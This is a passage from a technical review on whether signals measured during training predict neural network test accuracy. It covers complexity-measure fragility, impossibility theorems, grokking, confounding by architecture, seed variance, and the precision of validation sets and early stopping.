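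Zhang and Louis want every proposed measure to go through a fragility audit with three checks. The researcher first varies the optimiser and the learning rate and reports any large change in the measure without a similar change in test error. The researcher then checks that the measure ranks datasets by difficulty or follows the amount of label noise, and that it stabilises once training accuracy reaches 100%. Zhang and Louis also propose a score for how much a measure varies across runs with nearly the same test error, after subtracting the variation between random seeds.

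A measure can pass the stability checks because it contains no information. The number of weights has an instability score of about zero because the optimiser cannot change it, but it is also the same whether the labels are true or random. A tenfold change in learning rate, or a switch from gradient descent to Adam, is also not clearly "small". Some researchers would expect a good measure to react to such changes, because the optimiser influences which function the network learns. Zhang and Louis reply that a measure should change if and only if the predictions change.

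### Two learning-rate schedules for one function

A direct test of a measure's reliability needs two runs with different weights but the same predictions. Normalisation layers make this possible because they cancel any change in the overall size of a layer's weights. In the idealised case, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

Doubling the weights of such a network halves the gradient, because a step must be twice as long to change the function by the same amount. Suppose the weights have length 10 and the gradient has length 1. A step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weights by 0.1. If the weights have length 20, the gradient has length 0.5, and the matching step of 0.2 needs a learning rate of 0.4. So when the weights double, the learning rate must be four times as large to make the same change in the function.

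Zhang and Louis proved that a run of gradient descent with momentum, weight decay and fixed settings computes exactly the same function at every step as a run whose learning rate rises exponentially, if the weight decay changes to match. With a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0005, the theorem allows the second run's weights to grow by 0.05% per step relative to the first run's. After 20,000 steps they are about 22,000 times as large, but the two networks still give identical predictions for every image. Any measure that grows with the raw size of the weights is therefore much larger for the second network.

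Before computing any measure, Jiang and colleagues merged each normalisation layer into the preceding layer, a partial remedy that should divide out most of the extra size.

The two runs have the same training loss and predicted classes at every step, so signals based on losses or predictions, such as the summed training loss and the number of changed predictions, are the same for both. The path quantity C from the trajectory bounds is also the same, since it combines drops in the loss with a ratio of gradient lengths. Gradient disparity differs between the runs, because the gradients in the second run shrink as its weights grow. Naik and colleagues' weight-norm growth also differs, though it was only one of many inputs to their predictor.

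Training loss does less well on the check of whether a measure settles down, because it keeps falling after the network classifies every training image correctly. In the architecture-search tests, the ranking by training loss got worse at about this stage.

### Measuring the function instead of the weights

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on the marginal likelihood, here the probability that a network with random weights already fits the training set. The bound rises as this probability falls. For example, a network with random weights is much less likely to fit random labels than labels that follow a simple pattern, so the bound is higher for random labels. They estimate the probability with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes an infinitely wide version of the network.

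On two-class versions of the datasets, this bound was close to the test error and ranked MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly. It also fell with the test error as the training set grew, and rose smoothly with the share of wrong labels.

This bound is stable because it does not depend on the training run. Changing the learning rate or optimiser does not change it, so it cannot help in choosing either one or in deciding when to stop training. The infinitely wide model also cannot learn new features, which can matter a lot for accuracy. Zhang and Louis acknowledge both limits and use the bound to calibrate other measures, not as a general predictor.

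### What no bound can do

Some sceptics argue from mathematics instead of experiments. Suppose a family of networks can fit any labelling of 1,000 images, and 500 of them, with their labels, form the training set. Training produces a network that gets all 500 right. If its labels for the other 500 are also right, its error over all 1,000 images is 0. If the true labels of those 500 are coin flips, its error is about 25%. The training set and the network are the same in both cases, so any number computed from them is the same. An estimate of 12.5% is off by 12.5 points in both cases, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

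Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, in overparameterised settings, no estimate based only on the training set and the trained network is close to the true error for every training algorithm and every data distribution. Overparameterised here means that the training set is too small for any algorithm to learn all the possible labelling rules. If the training set has at most d/2 examples, where d is the VC dimension (the size of the largest set of inputs that the network family can label in every possible way), any such estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution.

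A second theorem also covers estimates that use the full training algorithm. It therefore applies to signals measured during a single training run, because the algorithm and the training set determine the run, apart from random choices that carry no information about new data. If an algorithm learns one group of rules well, and other rules produce training sets that look much the same, no estimate can be accurate for both groups. In one example with 11 classes, the true error is either 0 or about 91%. For a broad class of algorithms, any estimate is off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40% of the time. For comparison, choosing between the two values at random is wrong half the time.

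The theorems do not rule out the following:

- Estimates from a validation set, which use data that the theorems exclude.
- Bounds that are tight for a stated set of natural data distributions.
- Bounds that are tight for algorithms that cannot learn the problematic group of rules.
- A bound that happens to be tight for one particular network and dataset.

Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every new bound for overparameterised networks state an assumption about the data or the algorithm. They acknowledge that researchers can disagree about which published bounds the theorems cover and whether uniform tightness matters.

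The theorems concern how close a measure is to a network's true error, and a common reply is that a measure can rank networks correctly without being close. But ranking also depends on assumptions about the data. Suppose two networks fit the same training set but disagree about the remaining images, and either could be the correct one. Any score computed from the training runs puts them in the same order in both cases, so it is wrong in one. Rankings work in practice because photographs and their labels are not arbitrary. Most experiments on image classifiers therefore already rely on the assumption that Gastpar and colleagues ask for, without stating it.

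A bound can be tight even if its complexity measure is a poor predictor of test error. Zhang and Louis examined a set of bounds from 2022 that are among the tightest for neural networks. Each bound is the training error of a compressed version of the network plus a penalty for that version's complexity. As the training set grew, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the raw complexity measure in the penalty hardly changed. The bounds were tight mainly because compression had made the training error large.

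### When accuracy arrives late

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and doing well on new data. Power and colleagues first observed it on small algorithmic datasets, according to *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026). It looks like a clear counterexample to the reliability of any signal based on training loss, because the loss is low long before test accuracy rises.

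Amir builds a model in which training learns two parts of a task at different speeds. The error in each part shrinks exponentially, for example at a rate of 1 for the fast part and 0.05 for the slow part. The fast part accounts for almost all of the training loss. On new examples, the slow part mostly determines the classification score, and this score starts with the wrong sign. The population risk below is half the average squared distance between the scores for new examples and their targets.

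| Time | Training loss | Population risk | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.505 | 4.70 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.005 | 3.46 | 0% |
| 13.85 | 0.001 | 1.168 | 0% |
| 13.87 | 0.001 | 1.166 | 100% |
| 60 | 0.00001 | 0.012 | 100% |

The training loss has fallen by 99% by time 3, but accuracy on new examples stays at zero until about time 13.86, when half of the slow part's error is gone. The scores of all the new examples change sign within 0.01 time units of each other. Accuracy depends only on these signs, so it jumps from 0% to 100% while the risk falls by about 0.001. Halving the slow rate doubles the wait and makes the jump more sudden. Amir proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long while the length of the jump and the change in risk during it shrink towards zero.

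A forecast of accuracy from the training loss at time 3 would fail completely in this model. The slow part still contributes to the training loss, but its contribution can be arbitrarily small without changing when the jump happens. Validation accuracy would not help either, since it is also 0% until the jump. The loss on held-out data would show the steady progress, so a signal that followed the population risk could also be useful. The forecast fails partly because its target is accuracy.

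The model proves that such behaviour is possible, but Amir says that it need not arise in ordinary network training. The new examples come from a different set of inputs than the training data, and Amir chose the formula for their scores to produce the jump.

Amir's broader result has the same limit. It shows that no function of the training loss, the size of the weights and the training gradients can determine, in general, when a network reaches a given accuracy. The proof uses one training run and two tests, each with a single example. The two examples are opposite inputs with the same correct label, so the model gets one right and the other wrong. The proof does not apply to a test set drawn from the same source as the training data, because those examples cannot be chosen so freely.

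## Does the signal say more than the architecture and training settings?

A signal can rank networks correctly and still be of no use to the engineer who computes it. Suppose the deeper networks in a sweep have higher values of some signal and lower test accuracy. The signal then correlates with accuracy, but the engineer knew each network's depth before training. The signal helps only if it also predicts which networks of the same depth are more accurate. Statisticians call depth a confounder here because it affects both the signal and the accuracy. The learning rate was a confounder for the fractal dimensions that Tan and colleagues tested.

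### A correlation that vanishes within each architecture

The table shows eight invented runs, four with a shallow network and four with a deep one.

| Run | Shallow: signal | Shallow: accuracy (%) | Deep: signal | Deep: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 86 | 7 | 76 |
| 2 | 1 | 88 | 7 | 78 |
| 3 | 3 | 86 | 9 | 76 |
| 4 | 3 | 88 | 9 | 78 |

Over all eight runs, the Pearson correlation between signal and accuracy is -0.93, but it is zero among the shallow networks and zero among the deep ones. In the shallow networks, for example, runs with a signal of 1 and runs with a signal of 3 both average 87% accuracy.

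Partial correlation measures how strongly x and y still go together once a third variable, z, has done its work. One fits a straight line that predicts x from z and another that predicts y from z, and then correlates the errors of the two lines. The three ordinary correlations give the same answer directly:

r(x, y given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²) × (1 − r_yz²))

In the example, let z be 0 for shallow networks and 1 for deep ones. The variable z has a correlation of 0.95 with the signal and -0.98 with accuracy. The product of these is -0.93, which equals the correlation between signal and accuracy, so their partial correlation given z is zero.

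With only two architectures, a straight line passes exactly through both group averages and removes the whole effect of architecture. With three or more depths, the line may miss some averages and leave part of the effect in place, because accuracy need not change linearly with depth. The stricter control treats architecture as a category, subtracts each architecture's average from its runs, and correlates what is left.

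### Counting jumps in class separability

Jithendrakumar's jump count is a good test case because the paper reports both kinds of control. The experiments fine-tuned ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, all pretrained on ImageNet, for 50 epochs on each dataset. Each network had ten random seeds on CIFAR-10 and five on each of the other three benchmarks, for a total of 75 runs. For CIFAR-10-C, the networks trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and were tested on images with four types of corruption at full strength.

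Every five epochs, the software passes 1,000 training images through the network and measures class separability in each of its four blocks with the Fisher criterion:

separability = B / (W + B)

W is the sum, over all images, of the squared distance from the image's features to its class average. B is the sum, over all images, of the squared distance from the image's class average to the overall average. Suppose a block computes a single feature, with values 1 and 3 for two cats and 7 and 9 for two trucks. The class averages are 2 and 8 and the overall average is 5, so W is 4, B is 36 and separability is 0.9. If the cats moved to 3 and 5 and the trucks to 5 and 7, separability would fall to 0.5.

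A jump, which Jithendrakumar calls a phase transition, occurs when separability in any block changes between consecutive checks by more than 5% of that block's starting value. If a block's separability starts at 0.40, a change of more than 0.02 in either direction counts as a jump. Jumps in several blocks at the same check count as one. Counting jumps requires no test labels and little computation, so the count is a single-run signal.

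The table gives the average number of jumps and the average test accuracy for each network.

| Benchmark | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 jumps, 85.50% | 7.7 jumps, 79.64% | 8.7 jumps, 74.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.8 jumps, 56.63% | 7.8 jumps, 49.06% | 7.8 jumps, 46.16% |
| TinyImageNet | 6.6 jumps, 47.32% | 8.2 jumps, 47.26% | 8.6 jumps, 43.89% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.4 jumps, 64.94% | 7.2 jumps, 65.72% | 8.0 jumps, 63.12% |

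On the first two benchmarks, more jumps clearly go with lower accuracy. More jumps also go with more layers, even where the deeper network is no less accurate. On CIFAR-10-C, ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate than ResNet-18 but had 7.2 jumps to ResNet-18's 0.4. The same happened to a lesser degree on TinyImageNet.

### What remains after controlling for depth

The next table gives the Pearson correlations with test accuracy. The middle two columns are partial correlations, controlling first for depth as a number (18, 50 or 101) and then for architecture as a category.

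| Benchmark | Runs | Jump count | Jump count, depth as a number | Jump count, architecture as a category | Depth alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | -0.84 | -0.31 | +0.04 | -0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15 | -0.87 | -0.69 | -0.26 | -0.86 |
| TinyImageNet | 15 | -0.45 | +0.19 | -0.11 | -0.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 15 | -0.19 | +0.11 | -0.24 | -0.31 |

Across all 75 runs, the correlation is only -0.33. The correlations within CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are strong and very unlikely to be due to chance, but those within TinyImageNet and CIFAR-10-C are not statistically significant.

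Depth alone predicts accuracy better than the jump count on three of the four benchmarks, and the two are nearly tied on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, depth accounts for most of the jump count's correlation with accuracy, which is -0.838. The averages and spreads in the paper imply a correlation of about 0.836 between depth and the jump count. Multiplying this by depth's correlation with accuracy, -0.926, gives -0.774. The partial correlation formula divides the remainder, -0.064, by 0.207, which gives a partial correlation of -0.31 after controlling for depth. Controlling for architecture as a category instead brings it to about zero (+0.04).

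The only statistically significant partial correlation is the -0.69 on CIFAR-100 (p = 0.007), which Jithendrakumar takes as evidence that the jump count is more than a proxy for depth. But the control used there assumes that accuracy changes linearly with depth. On CIFAR-100, accuracy falls by 7.6 points between 18 and 50 layers and by only 2.9 between 50 and 101, so a straight line fits badly. The jump count follows a similar curve, rising from 0.8 to 7.8 and then levelling off, so it can correct the linear fit's errors without containing any information about individual runs.

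A label that is 0 for every ResNet-18 and 1 for every other network cannot distinguish two runs of the same architecture. Yet the reported averages and spreads imply that replacing the jump count with this label also gives a partial correlation with accuracy of -0.69, with depth treated as a number. Architecture alone is therefore enough to explain the significant result on CIFAR-100.

Jithendrakumar does not claim an effect on CIFAR-100 under the stricter control, noting that 15 runs are too few to establish one. The small sample also makes it hard to rule out an effect. Rough 95% intervals run from -0.71 to +0.34 for the CIFAR-100 correlation of -0.26, and from -0.34 to +0.41 for the CIFAR-10 correlation of +0.04. The data rule out a correlation of -0.84 among CIFAR-10 runs with the same architecture, but not a modest one.

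### Why the count could hardly vary within an architecture

The jump count had little chance to add information beyond the architecture and training settings. Checking every five epochs in a 50-epoch run allows at most nine or ten jumps, and the deeper networks recorded one at almost every check. For ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, the average of 8.7 and standard deviation of 0.48 are possible only if seven runs had nine jumps and three had eight. For ResNet-18, seven runs had one jump and three had none. With only two neighbouring values for each network, the count could not rank its ten runs.

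It is also doubtful that these events are sudden. Separability that drifts by a little over 1% of its starting value per epoch crosses the 5% threshold at every check, so a count of nine may just mean that the features changed steadily throughout training. Jithendrakumar did not test other thresholds, and doing so now would require retraining the networks because the saved records lack the separability values.

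The 1,000 TinyImageNet images cover 200 classes, so there are only about five per class. Class averages from five images are noisy, so even features unrelated to the classes would have a separability of about 0.2. This noise may help explain why ResNet-18 had 6.6 jumps on TinyImageNet and fewer than one elsewhere. Jithendrakumar's explanation is that the task is hard enough to make all three networks reorganise their features many times.

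### The rivals, and the unusual order of the networks

Jithendrakumar compared the jump count with six alternatives, and the jump count had the highest correlation of the seven on CIFAR-100. All of the alternatives except depth use test labels, so anyone who can compute those five already has the test accuracy. We can therefore learn little from those five about how the jump count compares with other signals that use only training data. Jithendrakumar lists sharpness and several measures of the internal features as untested competitors.

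The comparison also omits training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test accuracy, one of the six alternatives, had a correlation of +0.82 with test accuracy. The gap can widen as test accuracy rises only if training accuracy rises faster. It follows algebraically that the correlation between training and test accuracy must be at least 0.82, so training accuracy, which every training log contains, predicts test accuracy about as well as the jump count, or better. This also means that networks with lower test accuracy generally fitted their training images less well.

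Those less accurate networks were the deeper ones, the reverse of the usual order. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of scores computed before training, notes that networks with more weights tend to have higher test accuracy when the training setup suits them. Jiang and colleagues also found smaller generalisation gaps in deeper networks. Here, the smallest network was the most accurate on CIFAR-10, at 85.50%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports an average of 94.42% for a nine-layer ResNet trained from scratch for 64 epochs. The fine-tuning recipe probably suited all three networks badly, and the deeper ones worst.

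If the jump count mostly reflects depth, its correlation with accuracy should change sign under a training recipe that makes deeper networks more accurate than shallower ones. An engineer who preferred networks with few jumps because of these experiments would then choose the least accurate ones. Jithendrakumar tested only ResNets and one recipe, so there is no evidence either way.

### Settings as the baseline to beat

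In principle, no signal can contain information that the architecture and settings lack. Unterthiner and colleagues point out that once the training data and random seed are also fixed, each choice of hyperparameters leads to exactly one trained network with one accuracy. If the seed varies, a perfect forecast from the settings would miss only the differences between seeds. A signal can still make prediction easier, because learning how accuracy depends on a dozen interacting settings may take thousands of finished runs, whereas a rule such as "lower training loss, higher accuracy" may need none.

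A fair test therefore fits one predictor to the architecture and hyperparameters alone, fits another to the same inputs plus the signal, and compares them on new runs. In Jithendrakumar's CIFAR-10 runs, the average accuracy of each of the three architectures is enough for the first predictor to explain about 88% of the variance. The jump count alone explains 70%, but it accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance that the architecture leaves unexplained. Hyperparameters are just as strong predictors in sweeps that vary them. Naik and colleagues nearly halved the error by adding four hyperparameters to the loss and accuracy curves.

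Conditional mutual information does the same job without assuming straight lines. It measures how much knowing which of two networks has the higher signal reduces the uncertainty about which has the larger generalisation gap, among networks that share certain settings. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), the rules of a contest for predictors of generalisation, adopted it as a scoring method, with learning rate and depth as an example of settings to hold fixed. Jiang and colleagues had scored their measures this way on CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1:

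| Measure | No settings known | One known | Two known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.174 | 0.115 | 0.054 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | 0.050 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Number of weights | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.000 |

Once two settings are known, the score for the number of weights falls to zero, because depth and width determine that number. The sharpness measure, the best of the three, loses about two thirds of its score but still gives some information beyond those settings.

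Removing the influence of the architecture does not always improve a score. Accuracy depends partly on network size, so a score unrelated to size can rank networks worse. *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022) measured how strongly scores computed before training favour larger networks. On one benchmark, the correlation with the number of active operations in a network was 0.57 for SynFlow and -0.04 for SNIP. An engineer who wants a ranking can use a score that reflects size, as long as it ranks networks better than size alone does.

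Yang and colleagues also applied their method to networks that differ only in the widths of their layers. Their ranking computed before training predicted accuracy no better than a count of the weights. After they corrected the ranking with early validation curves, it did better than the count, with a Spearman correlation of 0.894 with accuracy. This supports the idea that training reveals something the architecture does not, but validation curves require held-out labels, so the result doesn't show that the same is possible without them.

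### Why differences between seeds leave little to predict

Repeating a run with different random seeds keeps the architecture and training settings fixed, so they can't confound a test of the signal. In ordinary training, however, these runs hardly differ in true accuracy, which leaves little for the signal to predict.

Jordan trained the nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and some pairs of runs differed by more than a point. To find out whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of the runs on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second half. Nearly all the variation came from which test images a network happened to get right. After subtracting this variation, Jordan estimated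 that accuracy on unlimited new images varies between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. The estimate for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet was 0.034 points.

Given these numbers, even a signal that matched each network's true accuracy perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.033/0.149 = 0.22 with the measured test accuracy. An experiment would need around 160 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. With five or ten seeds, it can't reliably distinguish a perfect signal from a useless one.

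Differences between seeds also matter little in practice, though researchers disagree on this. David Picard, in *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021), trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 50 seeds and found accuracies from 75.25% to 75.69%. He writes that a difference of half a point is often seen as an argument for publication. By Jordan's analysis, most of such a difference would disappear on new test images, and choosing the best seed would gain almost nothing.

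Seeds do matter when training is unstable or short. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, 1,000 times each. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy between seeds was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 points for the larger one. It was 0.52 points for the nine-layer ResNet trained for only 4 epochs. A signal that picked out the good seeds would be valuable in such cases.

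Jithendrakumar's deeper networks belong to this group. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds was 1.96 points for ResNet-50 and 2.54 for ResNet-101, and the limited size of the test set can account for at most about 0.4 points of that. So there were real differences in accuracy between seeds, but the jump count did not predict them.

### Varying the settings, and changing the signal on purpose

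Varying the training settings within one architecture produces larger differences than varying the seed. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) has a useful design, although it predicts how long grokking takes and not test accuracy. It trains a small transformer on addition modulo 97 and varies only the learning rate and weight decay. Over 26 test runs, whose delays differed by up to a factor of 41, the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by about 20%, so there was little left to improve. Changing the architecture raised the error to 18.0%, and changing the size of the task raised it to 23.3%. Reporting the variation between seeds next to the error shows how accurate any prediction could be.

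Training settings can also be confounders. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) trained 200 ResNet-18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates and types of data augmentation, and kept those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness here means how much the training loss rises when the weights move slightly in the worst direction, adjusted for the size of each weight. Among ResNets with the same augmentation, sharper networks had clearly higher test error. Over all the ResNets, the Kendall correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the measure and -0.36 for another. Unlike in the invented example, the link exists within the groups but not between them. An engineer who has already chosen an augmentation could use sharpness to compare ResNets, but not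 to choose the augmentation.

Sharpness also fell as the learning rate rose, whether or not a higher learning rate helped. It was nearly useless for predicting error among 50 BERT models that differed only in their seeds. On one deliberately difficult set of sentences, the models' errors varied widely, from 45% to 95%, yet the correlation between sharpness and error did not exceed 0.04 on any of the test sets.

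Interventions are a stronger test than any comparison of existing runs, because the experimenter changes the signal directly and measures the effect on accuracy. Andriushchenko and colleagues did this in some of their runs with sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The least sharp networks were not consistently the most accurate, and many vision transformers had the same test error although their sharpness differed tenfold.

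Nobody has yet done this for the jump count. Jithendrakumar suggests adding a penalty to the loss for changes in the features from one epoch to the next, and the paper's possible explanations predict different results. If each reorganisation of the features undoes part of what the later layers have learned, or moves the network away from useful pretrained features, preventing jumps should raise accuracy in a ResNet-50. If the jump count and accuracy are related only because both depend on depth, the penalty should reduce the jumps without changing accuracy.

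A signal can predict accuracy without causing it, so the jump count could still be useful for networks trained in the ordinary way even if the intervention failed. The failure would show that the count stops predicting accuracy when someone changes the training recipe in a way that affects the count. Zhang and Louis found the same weakness in the path norm when they changed Adam's learning rate.

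## Is a training signal better than setting some data aside?

A training signal that improves on predictions made from the architecture and settings alone should still be compared with held-out data. Accuracy measured on more held-out images is more precise, so one can express the quality of any forecast as the number of held-out images needed to predict test accuracy equally well.

### How precise a held-out set is

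Let p be the network's true accuracy. Give it a score of 1 for each held-out image it classifies correctly and 0 for each one it gets wrong. A single score has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The measured accuracy is the average of m such scores. If the images are independent draws, their variances add up to m × p(1 − p), and dividing the sum by m divides its variance by m². The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore

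√(p(1 − p) / m)

For a network with a true accuracy of 80%, this gives:

| Held-out images | Standard error (points) | Average error (points) | 95% of measurements fall within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.2 | ±7.8 points |
| 500 | 1.8 | 1.4 | ±3.5 points |
| 5,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | ±1.1 points |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 | ±0.8 points |

Comparing two networks on the same images is easier than these figures suggest, because images that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference. Suppose the networks have true accuracies of 80% and 81%, and that one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the images. With 5,000 images, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 points, compared with 0.79 if each network were tested on a different set of 5,000.

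A held-out set also gives a guarantee. If a network classifies all 100 held-out images correctly, its true error is below 3% with 95% confidence, because a network with a 3% error rate would do this less than 5% of the time. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses the general form of this calculation, which Langford published in 2005, and notes that no tighter bound exists for such error counts. The bounds computed along the training path need stronger assumptions and are usually much looser.

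### What a forecast is worth in images

The learned predictor of Naik and colleagues had a mean absolute error of 3.23 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the median accuracy was about 67%. For normally distributed errors, the mean absolute error is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. A held-out set with the same mean absolute error would have a standard error of 3.23/0.80, or about 4.05 points, so

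m = 0.67 × 0.33 / 0.0405² ≈ 135

The forecast is as precise as measuring accuracy on roughly 135 held-out images, or 0.27% of CIFAR-10's training set. This figure is approximate because it depends on the network's accuracy and because the predictor's errors were not normally distributed. It would be about 55 images for a failed network with 10% accuracy and about 150 for one at 50%. Runs that collapsed late produced a few very large errors.

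The comparison is also unfair to the predictor because it uses the first five epochs to forecast accuracy after 15, whereas a held-out set scored after epoch five measures accuracy at that point. If a network's accuracy is 55% after epoch five and 67% at the end, even a perfect measurement at epoch five is 12 points below the final accuracy. The 135 held-out images are equivalent to the predictor only if the engineer trains the network for all 15 epochs before scoring it.

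Naik and colleagues did not test a forecast that uses the validation accuracy at epoch five, which would be the fair comparison. In Hofmann and Mäder's artificial tasks, the training history was a better predictor than the current validation error after 12 epochs, but its advantage was no longer clear after 48.

### What setting data aside costs

Every held-out image is one fewer to train on, but too few held-out images give a poor choice of epoch. Sahu, Java and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Neural Networks With Benford's Law*, measured this trade-off. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different validation sets, 100 times for each size, and stopped by validation accuracy:

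| Share held out | Approximate number of images | Mean test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 53.9 |
| 0.04% | 20 | 56.2 |
| 0.16% | 80 | 57.4 |
| 2.5% | 1,255 | 58.0 |
| 10% | 5,000 | 57.9 |
| 20% | 10,000 | 57.6 |
| 40% | 20,000 | 55.5 |

Accuracy barely changes as the held-out set grows from 1,255 to 10,000 images. Holding out data lowers accuracy more when each class has few examples. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with 40% wrong labels and ordinary cross-entropy training, raising the held-out share from 5% to 30% lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 6.0 points on CIFAR-100.

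Sahu and colleagues also tried a stopping rule that needs no held-out images. It uses Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many natural collections of numbers (1 about 30% of the time, 9 about 5%). They measured how well the first digits of the network's weights correlated with these frequencies, and used that correlation in place of validation accuracy. This gave 58.97% accuracy, 0.93 points better than the best validation set. The difference is about four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. But they had chosen a network without dropout so that it would overfit. A larger network, DenseNet-121, never clearly overfitted, and its correlation rose and fell periodically, so there was little for a stopping rule to detect. They have no established explanation for why the weights should follow the law.

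Choosing the best of many networks by their scores on the same held-out set makes the best score too optimistic. Suppose an engineer scores 100 networks, all with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 500 images and reports the best score. If their sampling errors were independent, that score would be about 84.5% on average. Real networks tend to fail on the same images, which reduces the bias. For an unbiased estimate of the chosen network's accuracy, the engineer needs another held-out set that wasn't used to choose it.

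### Which validation score to follow

People who use a validation set can track its loss, its accuracy or another measure, and this choice can matter more than the size of the set. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They compared training for the full schedule and then picking the epoch with the best validation score with stopping once the score had not improved for 20 epochs.

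One of the scores was C-Loss, which is bounded, so a few confident mistakes cannot dominate the average as they can with cross-entropy. The table covers networks trained with cross-entropy. It gives the 95th percentile of the accuracy lost, as a percentage of each run's best test accuracy at any epoch, so one run in twenty lost more.

| Data | End of training | Validation cross-entropy | Validation C-Loss | Validation accuracy |
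|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Full schedule | 18.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Images | 20 epochs without improvement | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Tabular | Full schedule | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
| Tabular | 20 epochs without improvement | 17.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 |

No score is best in every setting. On tabular data, validation accuracy was the best guide after a full training schedule but the worst for deciding when to stop training, because it can stay flat for 20 epochs and then improve. On images, validation cross-entropy was a poor guide under both procedures. Ru and colleagues had already seen validation loss rise along with accuracy as networks became overconfident. Using validation cross-entropy as the baseline can therefore make a training signal look better than it is.

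Apicella and colleagues did not vary the size of the validation set, and they used the test labels to find each run's best epoch, which makes their reference point optimistic. Even so, an engineer who can run the full training schedule avoids much of the risk by finishing it and then choosing the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

### Getting the held-out images back

The simplest way to keep most of the data for training is to hold out a small validation set, and a 1% set did well in the comparison by Hölzl and colleagues. At 80% accuracy, a set of that size has a standard error of about 0.4 points on ImageNet but 1.8 points on CIFAR-10. The larger error may be why it did worse than the 10% set on CIFAR-10 with the transformer on clean labels.

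Ten-fold cross-validation uses every labelled example for both training and scoring, so its sampling error is small, but it takes ten times the computation. It also estimates the accuracy of networks trained on 90% of the data, which is usually slightly lower than the accuracy of a network trained on all of it.

Retraining on all the data takes only one extra run. The engineer holds out 10% of the images, finds that validation accuracy peaks at, say, epoch 60, and then trains a new network on all 50,000 images for 60 epochs. With minibatches of 128, the new run has about 23,500 steps, compared with 21,100 in the first run's 60 epochs, and it is not obvious whether to match epochs or steps. No held-out data remain to check the new network, so the engineer has to infer its accuracy from the first run's.

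Hölzl, Yuan, Sahu and their colleagues all compare their signals with validation baselines that train on the reduced set and don't retrain on all the data. Their experiments show that a training signal can beat a validation set used this way, but not that it can beat one followed by retraining. The results of Hölzl and colleagues suggest that it might not, since GWA trailed the validation set slightly when both trained on the same images. The signal's clearer advantage over retraining is that it needs one run instead of two.

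### Wrong labels in the held-out set

Yuan and colleagues argue that validation is unreliable when the held-out labels are as noisy as the training labels. For random mistakes, this is only partly true. Suppose each label has a probability r of being flipped to one of the other K − 1 classes, chosen at random, and a is the network's true accuracy. A correct prediction matches the recorded label if there was no flip, which has probability 1 − r. A wrong prediction matches if the flip happened to produce the same wrong class, which has probability r/(K − 1). So

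measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a) r/(K − 1)

The expected score is a straight line in the true accuracy a, with slope 1 − rK/(K − 1). The slope is positive whenever r is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes, so the better network still has the higher expected score. With ten classes and 40% flips, networks with true accuracies of 80% and 82% have expected scores of 48.9% and 50.0%. Anyone who knows r can also solve the formula for a. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, plotted measured accuracy against true accuracy for a network on MNIST with 36% flips, and the points for each epoch fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

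The noise does make the held-out set less informative. In the example, a gap of 2 points shrinks to 1.1, and the sampling error grows because the scores are near 50%. Measuring an accuracy of 80% to a given precision takes about five times as many images with 40% flips as with clean labels, and about 74 times as many with 80% flips. The 5% validation set of Yuan and colleagues has 2,500 images, so with 40% flips it gives about the same precision as 500 clean ones. A small noisy set can therefore lead to a bad choice of epoch even though the formula is correct.

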